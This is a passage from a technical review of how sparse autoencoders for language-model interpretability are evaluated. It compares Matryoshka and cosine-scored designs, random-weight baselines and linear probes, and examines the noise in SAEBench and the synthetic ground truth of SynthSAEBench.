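Matryoshka's advantage also depends on the language model. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results followed the same pattern as on Gemma, but Matryoshka had no lead on spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues think a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. If so, a researcher who tested designs on a small model to save compute would see Matryoshka's worse reconstruction and miss one of its main benefits.

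Testing on models trained only on board games avoids the problem of weak concepts, because the state of the board provides a complete list of features to look for. Bussmann and colleagues tested autoencoders this way on a chess model and found no clear advantage for Matryoshka. At L0 values above 150, it did slightly worse than the other designs, possibly because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions.

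### What the absorption score counts

The absorption test covers only the first letters of words, and its score depends on which latents count as a letter's main latents. The evaluator starts with the latent that best detects the letter and adds others as long as each one raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03.

SAEBench sets no minimum size for the contributions of absorbing latents. Suppose a main latent contributes 1 unit and fifty others contribute 0.01 each. The word's absorption score is then $0.5/1.5$, or 0.33, although the main latent fired and no single latent replaced it. The score therefore counts both real gaps in the main latent's firing and cases where the concept is spread thinly over many latents. An earlier version of the test was stricter because it also required an absorbing latent to affect the model's spelling, but it failed in later layers, where the model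 has already moved the information to other tokens.

The amount of absorption varies between models. At an L0 of 100, Jin and colleagues measured absorption rates of 0.147 for BatchTopK and 0.035 for Matryoshka on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 0.007 and 0.003. Reducing first-letter absorption is therefore little reason to accept slower training on that layer of Qwen, though absorption might still affect other general concepts there.

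### More width improves some scores and worsens others

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also got worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka generally improved.

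The spurious correlation removal test zeroes a fixed number of latents, usually 20, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. To check whether this explained the decline, the team varied the number from 5 to 500. Most ordinary designs still did worse at the larger width. ReLU improved, but from the lowest scores of any design.

Every SAE in this comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so the widest used about 16 times as much compute as the narrowest, but they may still have been undertrained. By the exponent that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2, an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about five times as many tokens to converge. Undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, whose widest versions had trained on more tokens, and the scores for absorption and for both tests that zero latents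 again got worse with width.

This matters for any method meant to add width with little extra compute, such as the Switch SAE at equal FLOPs. Mudide and colleagues evaluated it with measures that tend to improve with width. If width affects Switch SAEs as it does ordinary SAEs, the extra latents would make absorption worse. Routing could strengthen or weaken this effect, so absorption would have to be measured directly. There is more direct evidence for KronSAE, in which Kurochkin and colleagues found less absorption than in a TopK SAE of the same width.

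It makes little sense to ask how much extra compute BatchTopK would need to match Matryoshka's absorption score, because using that compute to widen the SAE would make its score worse. A method that reduced the compute needed for a wider SAE would be more useful for Matryoshka, which can use the extra latents without losing many of its general ones.

### Scoring latents by direction instead of length

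Cosine-scored SAEs change the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes a latent's strength from the inner product of its encoder weights $w_i$ and the activation $x$:

$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos(w_i, x)$$

If the activation is twice as long, every latent's inner product doubles. But most modern language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward layer reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested how much the length matters by exchanging either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, exchanging directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, measured by KL divergence. They therefore replaced the inner product with

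$$s_i = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a} \cos(w_i, x_c) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's offset, and training sets $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ the score is an inner product again, up to a constant factor, and with $a = 0$ it ignores length. A plain cosine without the scaling factor failed badly, with 97 percent of the latents dead, because the decoder still has to reconstruct activations at their full length. In the best version, each latent has its own $a$.

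Suppose BatchTopK has one slot left for two tokens. The first token has length 100, and its best remaining latent has a cosine of 0.3. The second has length 20, and its best remaining latent has a cosine of 0.9. The inner products are 30 and 18, so the first token gets the slot even though its latent is poorly aligned. With $a = 0.26$, the value learned when all latents shared one exponent, the scores before the common factor are about 1.0 and 2.0, so the second token gets the slot.

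The main comparison used 65,536 latents, an L0 of 80 and 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The variance and probing figures are averages over three runs. A latent counts as interpretable if a language model can use a short description of it to predict at least half of the held-out cases correctly.

| Encoder score | Variance explained | One-latent probing accuracy | Interpretable latents | Extra training time |
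|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.770 | 0.667 | 20.1% | none |
| Cosine, shared exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 | 21.3% | 8% |
| Cosine, one exponent per latent | 0.771 | 0.813 | 19.2% | 10% |

The methods tie on variance explained, so by that measure the cosine SAE is slightly less efficient because it takes 10 percent longer to train. They also tie on automated interpretability. But in one-latent probing, the cosine SAE makes 44 percent fewer errors, a very large gain for the extra training time.

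The probing gains are uneven. Accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 for identifying languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 for programming languages. It hardly improved for sorting Amazon reviews by product category, and for sentiment it fell from 0.915 to 0.880 in the version with separate exponents. Without the two language tasks, the average gain was still 9.1 percentage points. The average gain was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and the advantage disappeared in the later layers of models that use LayerNorm, another form of rescaling.

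### Did the ordinary SAE miss the concepts?

Naihin and Stambler attribute most of the gain to latents that the ordinary SAE never learned. They matched latents between the two dictionaries and found counterparts for only 8,661 of the ordinary SAE's 64,450 active latents. The unmatched ones mostly responded to length, and 86 percent of their firing occurred on the longest quarter of activations. When the probes could use only matched latents, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0.

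They report that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long on the longest quarter of activations. This is difficult to reconcile with the main result, in which overall variance explained is 0.77. Reconstructions that long imply a squared error of at least 72 times the activation's squared length, which should push overall variance explained far below zero. The two figures probably come from different samples or ways of averaging.

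A test in the paper's appendix also weakens the claim about missing latents. Naihin and Stambler took SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and swapped their scores without changing the weights. Using the cosine score in the ordinary SAE raised its probing accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, nearly matching the cosine SAE's 0.766. Using inner products in the cosine SAE lowered its accuracy to 0.698. So the ordinary SAE probably contained usable latents for these concepts, but its encoder's scores made them harder to detect. Inner-product scores grow with the length of the activation vector, so a few very long activations can dominate the average latent strengths that the probes use.

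The swap lowered variance explained from 0.709 to 0.599, so it doesn't produce a good SAE. But someone who needs only a detector can get much of the probing gain after training, with almost no compute.

Naihin and Stambler also claim a tenfold saving in tokens. At layer 9, a cosine SAE trained on 50 million tokens reached a probing accuracy of 0.786, compared with 0.613 for an ordinary SAE trained on 500 million. At layer 27, the figures were 0.849 and 0.762. A tenfold saving would require the ordinary SAE's score to rise steadily with training, and there is little sign of that. At layer 18, an ordinary SAE trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in three of the paper's experiments, which appear to use the same baseline, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.667. The cosine SAE scored 7 to 12 points higher than the baseline in each of the three experiments, so its lead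 is more reliable than the absolute scores or the claimed saving.

There is no such saving when quality is measured by variance explained. At layer 18, the cosine SAE explained 0.726 of the variance after 50 million tokens and 0.771 after 500 million. Stopping at 50 million would raise its normalized MSE by about 20 percent.

### Should probing decide?

The best argument for probing is that it uses labels from outside the SAE. Reconstruction measures don't show whether a dictionary has separate latents for French and German, and automated interpretability only measures whether a latent has a predictable meaning, whatever that meaning is. In the cosine experiment, both dictionaries had about the same share of describable latents, but one was much better at providing a latent for a concept chosen in advance. Such a latent is close to what someone needs when looking for a particular concept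 in a model.

An intervention also supports the probing result, so the difference isn't confined to classifier accuracy. Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 latents that their probes had rated most relevant to a concept. The intended effect was similar in both SAEs (0.44 in the ordinary one and 0.37 in the cosine one), but the side effects on other concepts were much smaller in the cosine SAE (0.017, compared with 0.30).

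However, one-latent probing in SAEBench examines at most 35 of 65,536 latents, or 0.05 percent. A method could do well on professions, product reviews and programming languages but badly on the unlabelled concepts that researchers use SAEs to discover. Cosine scoring gained most on languages and code, which are so easy to label that a researcher could train a classifier for them without an SAE.

Relying on probing can also lead a researcher to choose an SAE whose latents are mostly dead. In one of Naihin and Stambler's comparisons at 50 million tokens, an ordinary TopK SAE had 92 percent dead latents and explained 64 percent of the variance, while a BatchTopK SAE had no dead latents and explained 72 percent. Yet the TopK SAE had the higher probing accuracy, at 0.731 compared with 0.530.

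Probing is most useful for choosing between SAEs with the same width and L0 that reconstruct about equally well and have few dead latents. The cosine SAE meets these conditions, and its lead on Qwen is worth the small increase of 10 percent in training time. The choice is harder for Matryoshka because it reconstructs worse. Someone who wants general concepts without gaps should probably accept the worse reconstruction, but someone who wants to splice the SAE into the model and trace the model's computations has less reason to.

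## Cheap baselines: random dictionaries and probes without an autoencoder

Matryoshka and cosine-scored SAEs take longer to train but reach higher probing accuracy. The extra time is worthwhile only if no faster method reaches the same accuracy. Researchers have tested two alternatives: SAEs in which some weights stay random, and ordinary classifiers that use the language model's activations without an SAE.

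### SAEs with frozen random weights

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE can score without learning its dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and kept some weights at or near their random starting values. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Causal editing is the score on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing related facts.

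| SAE | What training could change | Variance explained | One-latent probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | encoder, and decoder directions up to a cosine of 0.8 from their start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | decoder and activation thresholds | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

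The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close in probing but falls far behind in causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. They also ran significance tests across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing, though its advantage on the last two measures was often surprisingly small.

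The soft-frozen SAE leaves 45 percent more variance unexplained than the trained one, with a normalized MSE of 0.215 compared with 0.148. On OpenAI's GPT-4 curve, closing that gap would take about 9,000 times the compute. That curve comes from another model and a different L0, but the contrast with probing is still large.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, lowered the causal editing score only to 0.681 and the probing score only to 0.637, so most of either score evidently doesn't depend on how far the directions can move.

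### Random weights don't make training cheap

These simple baselines test whether a score requires learned directions, but they save almost no compute. Each one trained on the same 500 million tokens as the full SAE and took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Freezing the encoder or the decoder removes one of the six large computations in a dense training step, which saves at most about a sixth of the arithmetic. With ideal sparse kernels, freezing saves practically nothing, because the encoder's forward pass must still run.

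An early training checkpoint is a baseline that takes less compute. In the same work, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training, or 25 million tokens, compared with 86 percent at the end. That is slightly better than the soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE after all 500 million tokens, even though most decoder directions had barely moved at the early checkpoint. If such a checkpoint also scored well in probing, the remaining 95 percent of the compute would be hard to justify by that measure.

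The baseline that takes the least compute uses the activation itself. Karvonen and colleagues found that probing only the single most useful dimension of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream gives an accuracy of 0.65. The soft-frozen SAE scores only slightly higher.

### SAEs on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For some SAEs, they replaced all the model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For others, they randomized everything except the token embeddings, or used the model as it was before its first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so the token no longer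 had a consistent representation.

The team scored the latents by having a language model judge whether marked tokens in a text fitted each latent's description. They summarized the judge's answers by the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the largest Pythia model, SAEs for the trained and randomized versions scored about the same, while the control was near chance. Variance explained was also often similar. On the smallest models, SAEs for the randomized versions scored lower.

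A random network can preserve structure from its input. If the word "serendipitous" always enters with the same embedding, the activations it produces tend to be similar, and an SAE can learn a latent for that word. Such a latent is easy to describe even though the language model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from randomized models by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if a latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract concepts, but stayed low in randomized models. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

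The SAEs in this experiment took as much compute to train as ordinary ones, so they aren't low-compute substitutes either. But their results are a reason to distrust a method that raises only the automated interpretability score, since the method may just produce more latents for single tokens. This may partly explain KronSAE's higher score.

### Linear probes on raw activations

An ordinary probe is a much stronger baseline. It is a linear classifier trained directly on the language model's activations, using labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with SAE-based ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing basketball players' names to detecting logical entailment. They used Gemma-2-9B and Google's published SAEs for it, and allowed each SAE probe up to 128 latents.

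To simulate someone choosing among several methods, the team picked the method with the best validation score for each task and then measured it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods changed the choice on 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They often generalized worse too. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French.

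A weak baseline could have reversed Kantamneni and colleagues' conclusion about SAE probes. SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation over a whole text beat ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of the datasets, but those ordinary probes used only the last token. When the team added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7 percent. The team also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better in probes with 16 latents, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

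In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety task. A linear probe recognized harmful requests with an AUROC above 0.999, even on new datasets with jailbreaks that weren't in its training data. Single SAE latents didn't fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents did, but they performed distinctly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a dense probe lost up to 0.048 in AUROC on the new data when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction error contained useful information.

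The difference in compute is enormous. Suppose a probe for Gemma-2-2B needs 4,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each. Running the model to its middle layer takes about 2 billion FLOPs per token, so collecting the activations takes

$$4{,}000 \times 100 \times 2 \times 10^9 = 8 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Fitting the probe's 2,304 weights adds almost no compute. The earlier budget for one SAE, with dense training on 8 billion tokens, was $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs including the activations, enough for about 37,500 probes. A method that cut that entire budget by a factor of ten would still use as much compute as 3,750 probes, and a probe on the SAE's latents needs labelled texts too. If the goal is accuracy on known concepts, none of the savings discussed in the preceding sections comes close to making an SAE worth training.

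Using an SAE takes less compute if someone else has already trained it, because the user only has to run the encoder. Lieberum and colleagues released Google's SAEs partly because training a full set is too expensive for most researchers outside industry.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

The main reply is that probes and SAEs are useful for different tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that the negative results concern tasks in which the researcher names a concept beforehand. A probe can check whether a headline mentions protests, but nobody can train one to list the unknown concepts that make people click on headlines. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, and a researcher can look for those that predict clicks.

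While comparing harmful and harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most predictive latents fired on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They fixed the data, which helped the linear probe as well.

Kantamneni and colleagues show that ordinary probes can sometimes do this too. They noticed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset through an SAE latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but later found that logistic regression could reveal the same errors. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

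The reply is convincing as a defence of SAEs, but it weakens the case for ranking them by their accuracy on labelled concepts. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post on the same probing work, says it is reasonable to pursue more ambitious SAEs, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones are great. Smith and colleagues, whose team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, still see value in SAEs of acceptable quality that need much less compute. If an SAE is a rough exploratory tool, it may be sensible to accept somewhat lower quality to save compute.

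### Tests that do separate trained from random dictionaries

Several works from 2026 describe tests on which random dictionaries do clearly worse than trained ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which researchers edited a few latents to control how a model works out which person in a sentence receives something. Frozen random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones. The review also notes that at two of the three sites Korznikov's team studied, causal editing scores for all SAEs cluster near 0.5, so only layer 12 of Gemma is informative on that measure.

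*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a dictionary with a random encoder and no training. The task was to match related items, such as corresponding terms in different languages, by comparing their active latents. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations. The comparison was not entirely even because 11 percent of the random latents never fired.

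The size of the gap depends on how much of the SAE stays random. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) scores latents by how much removing them affects the model. A trained SAE scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one, so most of the advantage came from training the encoder. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' hypothesis that an SAE mainly learns which of its nearly random directions to use.

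Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on image models and tested whether removing a latent has the same effect as removing its closest match in another SAE. Between trained SAEs, 12 to 70 percent of the pairs passed, depending on the image model, layer and width. When the second SAE had random directions, none did, but a random dictionary had almost no chance of passing. Two latents need directions with a cosine of about 0.87 or more to remove nearly the same part of an activation, and a few thousand random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions will almost never include one that close. The test is good evidence that training finds some of the same latents repeatedly, but it doesn't show whether they are the model's own features.

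A random dictionary is also an easy baseline to beat. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), all 15 SAEs were better than random directions at steering the model's output, but only two beat the difference in means, a direction computed from labelled examples with one subtraction.

Random weights even raise the score on some measures. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the latents that noticeably affect a model's output and found 328 in a trained SAE. Replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because nearly every latent then fired. Ranking SAEs by this count would therefore favor the random encoder.

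### Subtracting the random baseline

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design and examining the gap on each measure. This can change which method looks better. Suppose an ordinary SAE has a one-latent probing accuracy of 0.72, and a frozen SAE of the same design has 0.69. Trick A improves the training loss and leaves the frozen baseline unchanged. Trick B makes the dictionary much wider, which also improves the frozen baseline, because having more random latents makes it more likely that one matches a concept by accident.

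| SAE | Trained | Frozen, same design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Trick A | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Trick B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

B has the highest raw accuracy of the three, and A improves on the ordinary SAE by only 3 percent. After subtraction, A's improvement is 67 percent and B is worse than the ordinary SAE.

If the frozen baseline stays at 0.69 for every compute budget, subtracting it doesn't change A's compute multiplier. A's score and the ordinary SAE's whole curve fall by the same amount, so the ordinary SAE needs as much extra compute as before to catch up. B's multiplier falls below 1 because the ordinary SAE already has a larger difference between score and baseline. Someone who only needs detectors should compare raw scores, since a latent that detects profanity by accident is still usable. The difference is more relevant to someone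 who wants to know whether training found the concept.

The percentage gain is much less reliable than the table suggests. In the real experiment, probing accuracy was 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.692 for the frozen decoder, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014 over three runs. The difference of 0.029 therefore has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.026^2 + 0.014^2}{3}} \approx 0.017$$

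Dividing by a number this uncertain can turn a small improvement into almost any percentage, so it is safer to report the difference itself with its error. Variance explained doesn't have this problem, because the trained SAE's lead over the soft-frozen one is 0.067, with a standard error below 0.001.

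## Noise, plateaus and ground truth: how far benchmark scores can carry a compute comparison

In one-latent probing, a fully trained SAE beat one with a frozen random decoder by only 0.029. Scoring a single SAE twice can produce a gap nearly that large, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a May 2026 audit of SAEBench by David Chanin, one of the benchmark's co-authors. Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly, checked how well the scores separate SAEs during training, and compared them with known features in synthetic data. The results limit what can be concluded about compute from a benchmark score.

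### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin took one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, and ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores was noise. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 3.93\,\sigma$$

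for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 would be 1.96 if $\sigma$ were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

For default sparse probing with one latent, $\sigma$ was 0.009, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.035. For sae-probes, a variant added to SAEBench after publication, the smallest reliable difference is 0.004. This variant uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation (trying several settings on held-out data). The threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents zeroed, which is almost as large as the SAE's score of 0.094 on that metric.

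Some published gains are smaller than this. Chen and colleagues' adapters, for example, raised one-latent probing accuracy from 0.732 to 0.760, a gain too small to distinguish from noise with a single evaluation of each SAE. The thresholds are only a rough guide, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs that Chanin tested on Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama. The thresholds also leave out the variation between training runs, which can be much larger.

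### Telling similar SAEs apart

For the separation test, Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One set has four SAEs that differ a lot, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with L0 values of 50 and 100. Chanin trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and scored it at regular checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the SAEs' average scores divided by how much one SAE's score typically varies from checkpoint to checkpoint.

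The other set, four Matryoshka variants, is closer to what researchers usually compare. The variants differ only in how many smaller dictionaries each training step samples, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds on 300 million tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. He set the threshold at 0.20 because noise alone would produce a higher share less than once in a thousand cases.

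| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise, different SAEs | Share due to variant, similar SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | not tested | 14.2 | 0.39 |
| KL divergence | not tested | 10.4 | 0.12 |
| Downstream loss | not tested | 8.4 | 0.16 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.27 |
| Default sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 | 2.6 | 0.25 |
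| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.09 |

Only seven of the 34 measures met the bar on the similar SAEs: MSE, variance explained, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. MSE and variance explained carry the same information, so these are at most six distinct measures. Downstream loss and KL divergence did not meet the bar. The method underrates any measure that improves steadily, because it counts real progress during training as jitter, but MSE passed despite this.

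In default one-latent probing, 71 percent of the variation in scores came from the training seed and 5 percent from the variant, so a researcher who trains each variant once and compares probing scores would mostly be measuring differences between seeds. A different variant also scored highest with each of the three seeds, but this is weaker evidence because it would happen 38 percent of the time by chance.

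Two of the better measures also gave different winners. The variant that sampled one smaller dictionary had the lowest MSE with all three seeds, while the variant that sampled two had the best five-latent sae-probes accuracy with all three. The average rank correlation between measures (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.44 on the different SAEs and 0.08 on the similar ones.

These results come from one layer of one language model. The different SAEs were each trained once, and three seeds are the minimum for splitting up the variation. The exact shares of variation could easily change with more runs, though the four variants ranked in the same order by MSE for every seed.

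### Scores that fall during training

Targeted probe perturbation scores got worse with training on all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents, but improved when it zeroed ten or fewer. Spurious correlation removal scores fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens on the two BatchTopK SAEs, even at the test's standard setting of ten latents.

A compute comparison is meaningless if the score falls as training continues. Stopping early would count as an improvement, and a baseline that scored lower than the new method would fall further behind with every extra token, so no amount of compute would let it catch up.

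Chanin treats the decline as proof that something other than quality affects the scores. That conclusion is a little hasty, because longer training could make an SAE worse in some ways. For instance, absorption helps an SAE reconstruct with fewer active latents, so an SAE might learn more absorption over time. Telling whether the SAE got worse or the test is flawed requires data with known right answers.

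### SynthSAEBench and its two scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench for this purpose. Its standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. To create an activation, the program chooses which features are present, draws a strength $c_i$ for each, and adds them up with a fixed offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

About 34 features are present at a time, and some are far more common than others. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Within a tree, a child feature can occur only when its more general parent does, and children of the same parent never occur together. Training an SAE of the recommended width (4,096 latents) takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

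The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents and $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. An SAE with two latents, whose cosines to their features were 0.9 and 0.7, would have an MCC of 0.8.

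The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times. Suppose a latent fires on 100 activations, its feature is present in 80 of them, and the latent misses the feature on 20 others. Then 80 percent of its firings are correct and it catches 80 percent of the feature's occurrences, so its F1 is 0.8. F1 can disagree with MCC because a higher L0 makes latents fire when their features are absent, which lowers F1 but hardly affects MCC.

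The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained on the known labels averaged 0.974.

### Which benchmark scores follow the truth

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven L0 values, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so he couldn't check them this way.

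Sparse probing did fairly well. On tasks that involved detecting a single feature common enough for the SAE to have learned, one-latent accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC. For features probably too rare to have their own latent, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. The correlation with F1 was weaker, at 0.31 for the common features.

Probing scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected the common features with over 99 percent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE could improve a great deal within that range without any visible change in its probing score. On harder tasks, where the label depended on a combination of two or three features, the correlation between 16-latent accuracy and MCC rose to 0.87.

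Spurious correlation removal did much worse. Chanin included a perfect dictionary, whose latents match 4,096 true features exactly and always fire correctly. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, probably because it needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so a test that zeroes ten also removes latents unrelated to that concept. Among the trained SAEs, the score's correlation with MCC was 0.65 when the test zeroed ten latents but −0.64 when it zeroed 500. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents, the correlation was −0.03.

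These results make it hard to defend the falling scores as real declines in quality, and Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. The case for treating the declines as real is strongest at the larger settings, where a correlation of 0.65 is about as good as sparse probing's. But on three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal with ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each of those figures rests on five trained SAEs and one seed, so the range is partly noise. Matryoshka's lead on these two tests is therefore weaker evidence of quality, though the audit doesn't affect its lead on absorption, which Chanin didn't evaluate.

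### Lower error with the wrong features

On synthetic data, lower MSE often doesn't mean better latents. This makes MSE a weaker basis for compute comparisons, even though it separates SAEs more clearly than any test of their latents. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 despite explaining relatively little variance, while matching pursuit explained more variance but scored poorly on both.

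In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with one built from the true features. Both were allowed only five active latents, fewer than the number of features typically present. The trained SAE had incorrect latents but a lower MSE than the correct one (2.73 versus 4.88). They also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

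An SAE can lower its MSE by learning latents that are slightly wrong. Suppose there are two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. Half the activations contain only the first feature, and half contain both, giving $(1, 1)$. If the latents match the features, the SAE reconstructs the first kind of activation perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. If the latents are instead tilted towards each other, to $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.28, 0.96)$, the errors become 0.08 and 0.46, and the average falls by almost half, to 0.27.

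In other experiments, SAEs scored high on reconstruction without learning the right features, although the settings differ. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct width and L0 explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK SAEs, however, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

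Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs that reconstructed their data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. The median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.5 to 0.7. However, those SAEs used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, which a comparison at fixed L0 would not allow.

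*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the gap between reconstructing an activation and recovering the features behind it, and finds that the gap vanishes when features are extremely sparse. Nobody knows whether a language model's features are sparse enough for this to hold.

MSE still detects errors that other measures miss. Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The default sparse probing score barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither measure uses the decoder. Any reconstruction measure would have revealed that the SAE was broken. The RAVEL score also revealed it, falling from 0.697 to 0.290.

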